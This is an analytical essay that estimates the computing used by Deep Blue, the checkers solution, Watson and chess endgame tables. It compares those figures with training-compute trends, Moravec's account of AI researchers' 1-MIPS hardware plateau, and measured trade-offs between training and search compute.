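Deep Thought therefore had some training compute. If each game supplied 30 positions with 35 legal moves each, the program had about 900,000 moves to compare. Fitting 100 weights takes roughly 20,000 operations per comparison, so ten rounds would have taken about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations, not counting the shallow searches that prepared the data. This happens to be close to the training compute of AT&T's 1989 digit reader. A record of training compute could arguably list Deep Thought with this figure, but it would leave out nearly all the computing the program used to play chess.

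### Counting the work of one move

Each of Deep Blue's chips could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together they could in theory have examined about a billion, but the system sustained 200 million. More work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, according to Hsu, but the team chose to spend the time on chess knowledge.

Hsu estimates that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chip did for one position. Analysts can use this to express the chips' work in instruction-equivalents, the number of ordinary instructions that would do the same job:

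**200 million positions per second × 40,000 instructions = 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> instruction-equivalents per second**

**40 billion positions per move × 40,000 instructions = 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> instruction-equivalents per move**

At the sustained speed, searching 40 billion positions takes 200 seconds, close to the average of three minutes per move that players have in a tournament game.

The comparison with 2010 understates how unusual Deep Blue's computing was, because learned systems used much less compute in 1997 than in 2010. The trend line gives 1.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP for 1997, which Deep Blue would have matched in a sixth of a second. The largest estimate in Epoch AI's table for 1994–1999 is 3.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP, which Deep Blue would have matched in four seconds.

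The weakest number in the calculation is the 40,000 instructions per position. Hsu calls it an upper limit for one position but uses it as an average. If the slow evaluation accounted for most of those instructions, and only 15% of positions needed it, the average could have been nearer 6,000. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, rated the chips at 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which works out to 15,000 instructions per position.

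A good programmer would also not copy the chips step by step. For example, each chip's move generator worked out every possible move even when it needed only one. This took no extra time in hardware because the circuits for all 64 squares worked at once, but Hsu notes that it would be unacceptable in software.

Commercial chess programs used far fewer instructions per position. In early 1997 a hardware bug slowed a test chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, about the search speed of the fastest commercial program on a 180 MHz PC. If the PC performed one or two instructions per clock cycle, the program used roughly 500 to 2,600 instructions per position. The slowed chip won all ten games against two leading commercial programs. Since the two sides searched at about the same speed, the chip's more elaborate evaluation probably made much of the difference, so at least some of its extra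 work per position was useful.

### The 1997 match and AlexNet

Deep Blue made 260 moves in the six games (44, 45, 47, 56, 49 and 19). At 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> instruction-equivalents per move, the total is 4.2 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

That total is too high, because Deep Blue played some moves without searching, from a stored list of good opening moves called an opening book. In game 2 it played its first nine moves from the book. If it did so in every game, 206 moves remain and the total falls to 3.3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Deep Blue also had an "extended book" of statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games, which it used until move 19 of game 2. Even if the first 19 moves of every game had needed no search, the total would be 2.3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. None of these figures includes searching the machine did while Kasparov was thinking.

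AlexNet took about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP to train, so the two totals are similar. The main problem with comparing them is that nobody ever ran the 40,000 instructions, which are for a hypothetical computer imitating Deep Blue's chips. The chips also did little or no floating-point arithmetic, but this matters less because Epoch AI accepts whole-number operations for old systems.

IBM's history page *Deep Blue* gives the machine's speed as 11.38 billion floating-point operations per second. That would be only 57 operations per position, so the figure probably covers the general-purpose processors and leaves out the chess chips. Moravec rated the general-purpose part lower, at about 1,000 MIPS. The table shows what each figure implies at 200 seconds per move, with no deduction for book moves.

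| Way of counting | Operations per second | One move | Whole match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu, 40,000 instructions per position | 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 4.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Moravec, chess chips | 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| IBM, floating-point speed | 1.1 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 5.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Moravec, general-purpose part only | 1 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 5.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> |

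The match's computing is similar to that of AlexNet's training only if you count the chips' work. The match used about a third as much computing as AlexNet's training by Moravec's rating for the chips, but less than an eight-hundredth as much by IBM's figure. The claim that one move took more computing than a typical 2010 training run also holds only in the first two rows.

In every row, the match took more operations than Epoch AI estimates for the training of any 1990s system in its table, though the margin in the last row is narrow. The two lower rows are unreasonably strict because they leave out the chips that examined more than 99% of the positions.

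A more basic objection is that Deep Blue's total counts the computing used to play, which would have doubled with a second match, while AlexNet's counts the computing used in training. The difference is much larger when both systems are compared while running. AlexNet needs about 1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP to classify a picture. Deep Blue used about a million times as much on each move by Hsu's count, and about 1,500 times as much even by IBM's figure.

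The match is therefore a poor substitute for a training run, but it shows that a leading AI project of the 1990s could use far more computing than the training-compute record suggests.

### Chess machines during the AI winters

Deep Blue came at the end of a long line of chess machines. According to Hsu, early programs tried to imitate human thinking, and Chess 4.5, from Northwestern University, first showed in the late 1970s that raw speed might work better. In the early 1980s, Belle, which Bell Laboratories built from special-purpose hardware, became the first machine to reach national master level. Cray Blitz, which ran on a Cray supercomputer, and Hitech, a special-purpose machine from Carnegie Mellon, led the field in the middle of the decade. Hsu's own machines were ChipTest in 1986, Deep Thought in 1988, Deep Thought II in 1992 and Deep Blue in 1996.

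Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points against them. A rating of 2200 is roughly master level, 2500 is grandmaster level, and Kasparov's peak was 2851.

Early machines played too few games against people to get reliable ratings. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, instead estimates their strength from the quality of their moves, as judged by a much stronger later program. The table gives one result for each machine.

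| Machine | Year | Estimated rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.7 | 1978 | 2120 | ±490 |
| Belle | 1983 | 2180 | ±300 |
| Cray Blitz | 1986 | 2605 | ±315 |
| Hitech | 1988 | 2495 | ±270 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2780 | ±230 |
| Deep Thought II | 1993 | 2820 | ±215 |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 2850 | ±190 |

Regan calls the 1993 machine Deep Blue, but by Hsu's dates it was Deep Thought II. The estimates vary a good deal between events. For example, Deep Thought's was only 2205 at a 1991 tournament in Hannover. Regan still finds "steady progress" from 1978 to 2015.

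Computer chess kept improving during the second AI winter, despite federal funding cuts and the collapse of the expert-systems market. In 1988 a computer beat a grandmaster in a regulation game for the first time, and Deep Thought won a prize for performing at grandmaster level over 25 consecutive games. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion.

The table includes only one machine from the first AI winter, with a very wide margin of error. But other evidence suggests that chess programs improved during this period. They won several amateur tournaments in the 1970s, and in 1977 a computer beat a grandmaster at blitz, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game.

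Ordinary chess software improved too. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. The best program's rating rose fairly regularly from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of normal progress and came partly from a switch to faster test computers. AI Impacts was looking for sudden jumps rather than pauses, but it describes the progress as very regular, so a pause of several years seems unlikely.

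Moravec estimated that the number of move sequences chess machines could explore grew ten-million-fold in about forty years. From 1956 to 1997, that is a doubling every 21 months, almost exactly the rate Sevilla and colleagues found for training compute before 2010. The match may be a coincidence, since ten million is a round number and the calculation uses only the start and end of the period. But both rates are roughly what one would expect if researchers mainly relied on computers getting faster.

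Most AI researchers did not get such machines. Moravec wrote that the computing power available to AI programs had stagnated for decades, and that computer chess was the major visible exception because its prestige attracted large computer companies and chip designers. Bell Laboratories and IBM paid for chess machines, much as AT&T and IBM produced the largest known training runs of the second winter.

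People who built chess machines disagreed about how much speed alone could improve their play. In 1990, Hans Berliner, who led the Hitech project, and his colleagues concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Hsu's team predicted the same year that a search of 14 or 15 plies, with extensions beyond 30, would reach a rating of 3400. Regan judges that Deep Blue ended up between the two predictions.

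The matches against Kasparov gave some support to Berliner's side. Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games in 1996, but Kasparov then found its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that "computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice". For the rematch, the team put as much chess knowledge as it could on a redesigned chip and treated speed as secondary. Deep Blue won, but its improvement may not have been the only reason. Regan estimated that Deep Blue played at a rating of 2850 in the rematch and Kasparov at only 2585, far below his official rating of about 2815. The margin of error for Kasparov's estimate, however, is 260 points.

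### Checkers, Watson and endgame tables

Some large AI computations after Deep Blue also involved little or no learning. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They combined a search forward from the opening position with tables of perfect play like those in Chinook. The computation began in 1989 and ran on dozens of computers, with some interruptions.

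If the checkers project used 50 ordinary computers, each performing a billion instructions per second for six years, it would have performed roughly 10<sup>19</sup> instructions. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, but even a large error would leave it far above the trend line for training compute, which gives about 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP for 2007.

IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, is a less clear case. It searched a large store of text for possible answers and gathered evidence for each one. It used learning to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence, but most of its computing went into answering questions. The commonly quoted peak speed for its hardware is 80 trillion operations per second. At three seconds per question, Watson could have used at most 2.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations on each, or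 about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> for a match of 120 questions.

Around 2012, researchers in Moscow used the Lomonosov supercomputer to work out perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces. The tables take up 140 terabytes, according to Regan, and include a position in which the winning side needs 545 moves to force checkmate. If producing each byte took 1,000 instructions, which seems a cautious assumption, the computation took 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> instructions.

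| Computation | Year | Rough total (operations) | Training compute around that time (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's match | 1997 | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> (trend line) |
| Solution of checkers | 2007 | 10<sup>19</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> (trend line) |
| Watson's match | 2011 | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> (trend line, 2010) |
| Seven-piece chess tables | About 2012 | 10<sup>17</sup> or more | 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> (AlexNet) |

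On a chart, these computations would start more than five orders of magnitude above the training series and show no clear upward trend. Training compute would catch up with most of them around 2012 and soon far exceed them. Training AlphaGo Zero in 2017 took about 15,000 times the compute estimated here for solving checkers.

Four famous examples are too few to show a trend, and their totals depend mostly on how long each job took, so the lack of a trend is not evidence that search programs stopped using more computing. Watson's three seconds per question add up to six minutes, Deep Blue's moves add up to about 14 hours, and the checkers estimate assumes six years. The order by speed is completely different. Watson was the fastest, at 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, while Deep Blue ran at 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> and the checkers computers at 5 × 10<sup>10</sup>.

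Counting the computing used for a single move or a whole career, instead of a match, could also shift a system's position on the chart by several orders of magnitude.

### Better software on slower hardware

Deep Blue's enormous total also partly reflects the software of its time. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tests how much computing a modern program needs to play as well as Kasparov. A hardware overhang is a situation in which computers are already fast enough for a task but the algorithms are still poor.

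Hippke used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs without a neural network. He limited the number of positions it could examine instead of running it on old machines, and played 10,000 matches between slower and faster versions and some older programs. He used published benchmarks to work out which old computers would have reached each speed.

Stockfish reached a rating of 2850, about Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. With the right software, an ordinary PC could have played at world-champion level three years before Deep Blue did.

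By Hsu's count, Deep Blue performed 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> instruction-equivalents per second, nearly 120,000 times as many as Stockfish needed. With Moravec's lower rating for the chips, the ratio is about 44,000. Hippke's own estimate of the gain from better algorithms is much smaller, two to three orders of magnitude, because he compared Stockfish with the best PC programs of each period. Those programs already got more strength from each instruction than Deep Blue did, at least by Hsu's generous count of the chips' work.

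Counting positions avoids having to convert chips into instructions. In a similar experiment, Houdini 3 had an estimated rating of 2779 when it searched 256,000 positions per move and 2913 when it searched 512,000. Kasparov's level falls between the two, so to reach it Houdini needed roughly 80,000 to 160,000 times fewer positions than Deep Blue examined.

Part of the saving comes from late move reduction, a method Regan describes in which a program searches the most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. With alpha-beta pruning alone, each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about six. Late move reduction can bring that factor below two. Over 12 plies, a factor of six gives about two billion positions, compared with about 4,000 for a factor of two. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, late move reduction can miss a good move, but the extra depth usually more than makes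 up for it.

The ratings in these experiments are less certain than the hardware figures. Hippke puts the error in the computing estimates at perhaps 20%, and certainly below 50%. But the ratings come from games between programs, and Regan points out that such games do not link them to the human rating scale. In 1997, the chess chips' results against PC programs implied a lead of 300 to 500 points, but Hsu thought this had no bearing on the chips' real strength, because they kept exploiting the same weaknesses in the programs. Stockfish on a 486 might therefore have done worse against Kasparov than its rating suggests.

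Hippke also kept the amount of memory constant, although a PC from 1994 had far less than a modern one. A second version of the experiment in 2021, with published data, gave somewhat different numbers but a similar overall result.

A 2014 test cited by Regan supports the main finding. A then-current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times faster.

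The 68 MIPS figure counts only the computing Stockfish uses while it plays. It excludes the computing used for the massive numbers of test games that developers of modern chess programs run to set the programs' weights.

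## What does the record show if one counts the computers researchers had?

Most AI researchers had far slower machines than the chess teams did. Moravec estimated that a typical AI program ran on a computer of about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990. The computer's speed started to double every year only after that. The trend line for training compute rose about 120,000-fold over the same thirty years. Researchers could have closed that gap by running programs for longer, but the few run times on record suggest that they did so only slightly. The largest training runs also grew much less than the trend line implies.

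### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec measures the speed of the machine that an individual AI program could use. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) names the machines, and Moravec's *Power and Presence* gives some of the prices.

| Period | Typical machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | Similar to a 1990s supercomputer | "A good fraction" of 1 MIPS |
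| 1960s | DEC PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | "A good fraction" of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | DEC PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | DEC VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

By Moravec's figures, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990. AI laboratories used nearly all of that improvement to buy cheaper computers instead of more powerful ones.

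Moravec's explanation starts with the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which made the United States willing to fund even unlikely technologies in case a rival developed them first. AI groups could then use computers that cost up to $10 million. Military support fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and the leading centres made do with ageing equipment. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but it had to cover many more research groups, so they bought cheaper machines. By 1990 a 1-MIPS computer cost so little that nobody had a reason to buy a slower one, and researchers' computers finally got faster as hardware improved. The typical machine reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. A later version of the chart, *AI's Sudden Boil*, adds a figure of 1,000 MIPS for 2000.

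Falling budgets explain the 1970s better than the 1980s. Moravec writes in the chart's caption in his book that the number of computers rose "as funding decreased" (Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*). But in the National Research Council's figures, federal spending on AI research more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, just as researchers were moving to $10,000 workstations. Many were glad to move, because having their own workstation spared them the delays of a shared computer. In that decade, the use of cheaper machines reflected AI's spread to more people at least as much as a lack of money.

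Moravec counts chess as an exception to the plateau, and thinks oil exploration and intelligence work were probably exceptions too, since those two fields paid well enough to justify the largest computers. Chess programs often ran on borrowed computer time. According to Moravec, the Control Data and Cray supercomputers that played chess were being tested before their makers shipped them to weapons laboratories.

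### Hanson's objections

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, published in the same journal as the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace of AI. If it was the median researcher's, he argued, funders could speed up the field by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the fastest machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed to show what that machine was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, supercomputers with thousands of simple processors, before 1990.

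Moravec replied that only a few fields ever had supercomputers. Nearly all of these machines were at laboratories that designed nuclear weapons or at the National Security Agency, and AI researchers could not afford one. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, and others had also taught generations of students that they didn't need one.

A few AI laboratories received Connection Machines but hardly used them. The processors were arranged in a grid and communicated slowly. During a sabbatical with the manufacturer in 1992, Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot's mapping program on a model with 4,096 processors. The program repeatedly had to line up two grids, and it never ran faster than about 40 MIPS. Two workstations like the one on Moravec's desk, which provided 20 MIPS, would have done as well. In Moravec's experience, special-purpose machines took about five years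 to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less.

This is a good account of why one kind of supercomputer disappointed, but it doesn't show which machine was the fastest available to AI in each decade. Moravec also wrote that pooling "the few millions" spent on AI over the decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer. That is hard to reconcile with the $10 million machines in Moravec's own history, or with federal spending of more than $100 million in 1984 alone.

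Moravec agreed that firing researchers and giving all the computers to 1% of the sites would give each of those sites a hundred times as much computing power. But he said that computing power was doubling every year, so they could get the same gain by waiting about seven years, and that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that each remaining researcher would still have ten times as much money, since a tenth of the funding would be split among a hundredth of the researchers.

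Moravec then built a small model which assumes that human-level AI needs 10<sup>8</sup> MIPS, that a workstation starts at 100 MIPS and costs as much per year as a researcher, and that the price of computing halves annually. A thousand researchers with a workstation each would each have enough computing in year 20. If 125 researchers shared the same computing budget, they would each have enough in year 17, and ten researchers would in year 14. Spending the saved salaries on computers as well would gain at most another year. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in time, because discoveries depend partly on luck, and a larger group has more chances to be lucky.

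Hanson replied that the model left out how many trials progress requires, what each trial costs, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. Moravec still held that computing power determined how fast AI advanced under ordinary conditions. But if progress also depends on how many people are trying things, the spread of 1-MIPS machines to more researchers could have advanced the field even though no single program ran faster.

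Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition are fields in which speed obviously matters, and many AI researchers had avoided them for that reason. They chose problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew, where a faster computer might not help. Moravec answered that these researchers had made "a giant mistake" by trying to imitate only conscious thought. Most human intuition is unconscious, and Moravec thought that matching it would take trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would speed up gathering that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but he accepted that larger AI systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted.

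Hanson's point holds up well for expert systems, since a faster computer would not have filled the gaps in their knowledge or made their rules easier to maintain. Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, made a similar point about Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform but produced little.

Moravec argues in his paper that faster machines let programs learn things that people previously had to write, which is a better reply than any in the exchange. In the late 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, software for reading printed text used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. Sphinx II, a 1992 speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing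 circuits, and had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings. Programs can therefore lack knowledge partly because researchers lack computing power. The thresholds are only approximate, though, since AT&T's networks learned to read handwritten digits in 1989 on machines well below 100 MIPS.

### How flat was the plateau?

MIPS is a crude unit. Anders Sandberg, another commentator, noted that the figure depends heavily on the benchmark and the processor's design, because an instruction on one machine can do as much work as several on another. He expected most such estimates to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Moravec answered that the standard benchmarks for recent machines usually agreed to within a factor of two. That agreement does not support the figures for the IBM 704 or the PDP-10, which were obsolete long before those benchmarks existed.

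Moravec's paper has an appendix of data on computing per dollar, but names only a few machines in support of the AI chart. Records from Stanford's AI laboratory, where Moravec was a student, allow a partial check of the chart. According to *Hardware*, part of SailDart, an online archive of the laboratory's files, many users shared one main computer, which went through three generations of DEC machines. Moravec lists the same three machines, and a SailDart timeline dates the PDP-6 to 1966, the first PDP-10 (model KA) to 1968 and its successor (model KL) to 1976.

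The speeds of the PDP-10 and the KL are less certain. Moravec rated the PDP-10 at just under 1 MIPS and the KL at 1.5 MIPS, which would make the upgrade modest. But in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy expected the KL to be five times faster, finishing an image-processing job in 32,000 seconds instead of 160,000. If he was right, the laboratory's computer improved a good deal in the middle of the plateau, and the older model ran at only about 0.3 MIPS, given Moravec's rating of the KL.

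Sharing matters more than either estimate. *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976), the essay McCarthy was criticising, estimated that each user of a shared PDP-10 got about a tenth of its power. Writing in a reasonably efficient high-level language instead of the best machine code slowed a program by another factor of ten, and using an interpreter, which translates the program step by step as it runs, could slow it by ten more. A researcher who moved from a shared PDP-10 to a personal 1-MIPS workstation in the 1980s therefore had about ten times as much computing power as before, although the chart shows no change.

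One user's memory supports the plateau for the years after 1976. In a comment on Shape of Code's *relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023), a reader recalls that computers got cheaper but not faster in the decade between the KL and the mid-1980s workstations, which only got back to the KL's speed for Lisp programs. The same reader calls the VAX's usual rating of 1 MIPS a gross overestimate.

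The plateau also seems to have ended before 1990 for some groups, since widely available computers reached 10 MIPS by the end of the 1980s, according to Moravec's own paper. Its chart starts at about 0.1 MIPS and reaches 1 MIPS around 1960. Allowing for errors at both ends, the computing available to one program may have grown ten- to a hundredfold between 1960 and the end of the 1980s, far less than the 100,000-fold growth in computing generally.

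### Longer runs on the same machines

Training compute can grow on a machine of fixed speed if the runs get longer. The compute totals in the table come from the line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to pre-2010 systems. The table shows how long each total would take at 1 MIPS if every instruction performed one operation that counts towards training.

| Year | Training compute on the trend line (FLOP) | Time at 1 MIPS |
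|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 7 × 10<sup>5</sup> | 0.7 seconds |
| 1970 | 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 34 seconds |
| 1980 | 1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 28 minutes |
| 1990 | 8 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 23 hours |

Lengthening runs from less than a second to about a day could in principle account for the entire increase. Falling prices would have encouraged longer runs. If a computer lasts five years, a day on a $10 million machine costs about $5,500, while a day on a $10,000 workstation costs about $5.50.

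Growth of this kind could not have continued for much longer. In 2000, a training run on the trend line would have taken 47 days at 1 MIPS, but just over an hour at the 1,000 MIPS that Moravec gives for that year. So computers became faster in the 1990s at a much higher rate than the trend in training compute.

Real runs from around 1960 used far more computation than the trend line implies. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reported in 1959 that a program on an IBM 704 could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than the person who wrote it. The program usually took about 30 seconds over each move, so it would have made only about a thousand moves in that time. Even at 0.1 MIPS, nine hours would be 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> instructions, about 7,000 times the trend line's value for that year. Much of this computation was search, but Epoch AI's estimate for the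 1960 perceptron, 7.2 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP, is also about a thousand times above the line. The table's one-second run for 1960 comes from a line through widely scattered points and does not describe what the leading researchers did with their computers.

Thirty years later, AT&T's first digit-reading network trained for three days, about eight times as long as Samuel's program. Karpathy identifies the computer as a Sun-4/260. The run's total of 6.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP is close to the trend line.

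The Sun was faster than 1 MIPS. Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1*, gives the Sun's clock speed as 16.67 MHz, so at one instruction per clock cycle it could have reached about 17 MIPS at most. If it averaged 10 MIPS, it performed 2.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions in three days, or about 40 for every operation that counts towards training. The others would have fetched and stored numbers, kept track of loops and run the group's Lisp-based software. At 1 MIPS the same training run would have taken a month.

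Longer runs alone do not explain the growth. Between Samuel's program and the digit reader, running time rose about eightfold, while machine speed probably rose between tenfold and a hundredfold. Two runs are a small sample, and both come from companies, IBM and AT&T, that could afford better equipment than most universities. But the training-compute record consists largely of notable systems from places like these, whereas Moravec described the ordinary AI laboratory, so some of the mismatch between the two series comes from comparing exceptional projects with typical computers.

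The same overhead helps to explain why the record for training compute did not rise from 1960 to 1987. At 40 instructions per operation, three days on a 1-MIPS computer would yield 6.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP, nine times the perceptron's estimated total. A tenth of a shared machine would yield 6.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP over the same period, slightly less than the perceptron's total. Efficient code would have done much better, so the hardware did not make a new record impossible. McCarthy also mentions in his comments that Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds (44 hours) of computer time, so even a student could get days of it in total. But to beat the old record by a wide margin in the 1970s, a researcher would have needed either very efficient software or a large share of the laboratory's main computer for days at a time.

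The largest training runs fit slow growth in machine power better than they fit the published trend. Training compute rose about 240-fold in the thirty years from the perceptron to AT&T's second digit reader, which used 1.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP. That is a doubling every 3.8 years, compared with every 21 months on the trend line.

In the 1990s researchers could use faster computers, use more of them and run them for longer, all at the same time. Moravec told Hanson that he had run learning programs on a few dozen workstations at a time, for weeks over the holidays, and that many others had done the same. Thirty 20-MIPS workstations would perform 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> instructions in two weeks, nearly 300 times as many as the Sun did in AT&T's three-day run. Programs that did not learn also benefited. In 1996 the theorem prover EQP proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove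 for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. The run took about 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> instructions, none of which were training compute.

### The plateau and the AI winters

The decades Moravec called "the frozen winter of 1-MIPS computers" don't coincide with either AI winter. The plateau began around 1960, when AI was well funded, and continued through the expert-systems boom of the 1980s. It ended by 1990, in the middle of the second winter. By 1993 a personal computer provided 10 MIPS, so the computing available to each program was growing quickly while money for AI was supposedly scarce.

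The price of the typical machine also fell in both good and bad years. It dropped from $10 million to $1 million as the generous funding of the 1960s ended, but most of the fall from $1 million to $10,000 came during the boom of the 1980s. Moravec's series depends on how much money AI had, how many people shared it and how cheap computers had become, and many combinations of the three can produce a flat line.

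The strongest sign that AI researchers were short of computing power in the 1970s is a comparison with other fields. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, a later essay by Moravec, contrasts AI research, which "limped for a decade on old hardware", with the weapons laboratories, which repeatedly bought new supercomputers. At Stanford, the KA model was the main computer from 1968 to 1976. Moravec says DEC donated its replacement because the laboratory had contributed to the design. The upgrade is therefore weak evidence about Stanford's research budget, but it gave researchers a faster machine during the first AI winter.

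Stanford's disk storage followed a course almost opposite to the usual story of the winters. SailDart reconstructs its size from old versions of the operating system:

| Date | Disk storage (megabytes) |
|---|---|
| November 1972 | 304 |
| June 1974 | 609 |
| March 1979 | 1,241 |
| January 1984 | 776 |
| January 1988 | 155 |

Storage at the Stanford laboratory doubled during the first winter, despite fluctuations in 1975, and shrank during the boom. The later cuts probably had more to do with the machine's age than with money for AI, since the laboratory had merged into the computer science department in 1979 and cheaper computers were available elsewhere. Still, the figures don't support the idea that the first winter left Stanford's researchers with less equipment.

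Stanford is only one laboratory, and an unusually prominent one. A proper test of Moravec's explanation would need similar inventories from MIT, Carnegie Mellon and some smaller groups, along with the prices they paid and the number of people who shared each machine. Federal totals for AI research can't replace these records, because they cover salaries as well as computers. Recorded purchase prices may also be misleading. According to SAIL's *Take Me, I'm Yours* (1991), a humorous farewell message in the voice of Stanford's computer, Stanford got several components of the original PDP-6 for a tenth of the correct price because a DEC salesman misplaced some decimal points in the quotation.

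## Can computing spent on learning and on search be put on one scale?

Compute spent on learning and on search can be put on one scale when the systems are of the same kind, but only over a limited range. In an experiment with the board game Hex, a program with a tenth of the training compute needed about 15 times as much run-time compute to play equally well. Applying rates like this to Deep Blue gives it a training equivalent anywhere between the compute used to train AlexNet and that used for the largest models of 2026, which is too wide a range to plot.

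### How researchers measure an exchange rate

The exchange rate between training and run-time compute is the factor by which run-time compute has to rise to keep performance the same after a tenfold cut in training compute. To measure it, researchers need versions of one system with different amounts of training, and a way to vary how much each version computes before it acts.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones used the method behind AlphaZero, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. During play, AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position, or node, at a time and uses the network to judge each new position.

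All the networks trained with searches of 64 nodes. Jones then took saved versions from the 9 × 9 board and had them play with searches of between 1 and 512 nodes. The ratings had a fixed point, because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards of this size. For every tenfold increase in training, a player could cut its search about 15-fold and stay equally strong, until only one node was left. Since 15 is about 10<sup>1.18</sup>, this gives:

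**increase in run-time compute = (cut in training compute)<sup>1.18</sup>**

A hundredfold cut in training would therefore need about 225 times as much run-time compute.

The result surprised Jones, who had expected running the program to take much less compute than training it. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the position on the board, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

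Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Epoch AI, 2023) repeated and extended the Hex experiment and looked at other techniques. The rate depended on how well the program already played. The table converts some of the results from orders of magnitude.

| Technique | Run-time increase that offsets a tenfold cut in training | Largest cut in training it can offset |
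|---|---|---|
| Tree search, weaker Hex players | About 40-fold | About 10-fold |
| Tree search, strong Hex players | About 5-fold | About 40-fold |
| Many attempts, answers costly to check | About 28-fold | About 10-fold |
| Many attempts, answers cheap to check | Roughly 30- to 100-fold | 1,000- to 10,000-fold |

Programs close to perfect play can no longer trade training for search. The Hex programs could not reach perfect play through extra training alone, so they needed some search.

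Repeated attempts work best when answers are easy to check. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With a 1% chance per attempt, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 almost always does. But they help only if somebody can pick out the right answer. Villalobos and Atkinson saw the largest trades only in programming problems, where automatic tests can check the result, and in formal mathematics, where a computer can check the proof.

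### Why Deep Blue has no reliable training equivalent

To put Deep Blue on a training-compute chart, we could estimate how much training a program would need to play as well while examining only one position per move. Deep Blue examined about 40 billion positions per move, so the search would have to shrink by 10.6 orders of magnitude. At Jones's rate, each order of magnitude of extra training replaces 1.18 orders of magnitude of search, so this would take 10.6 ÷ 1.18, or about nine orders of magnitude more training.

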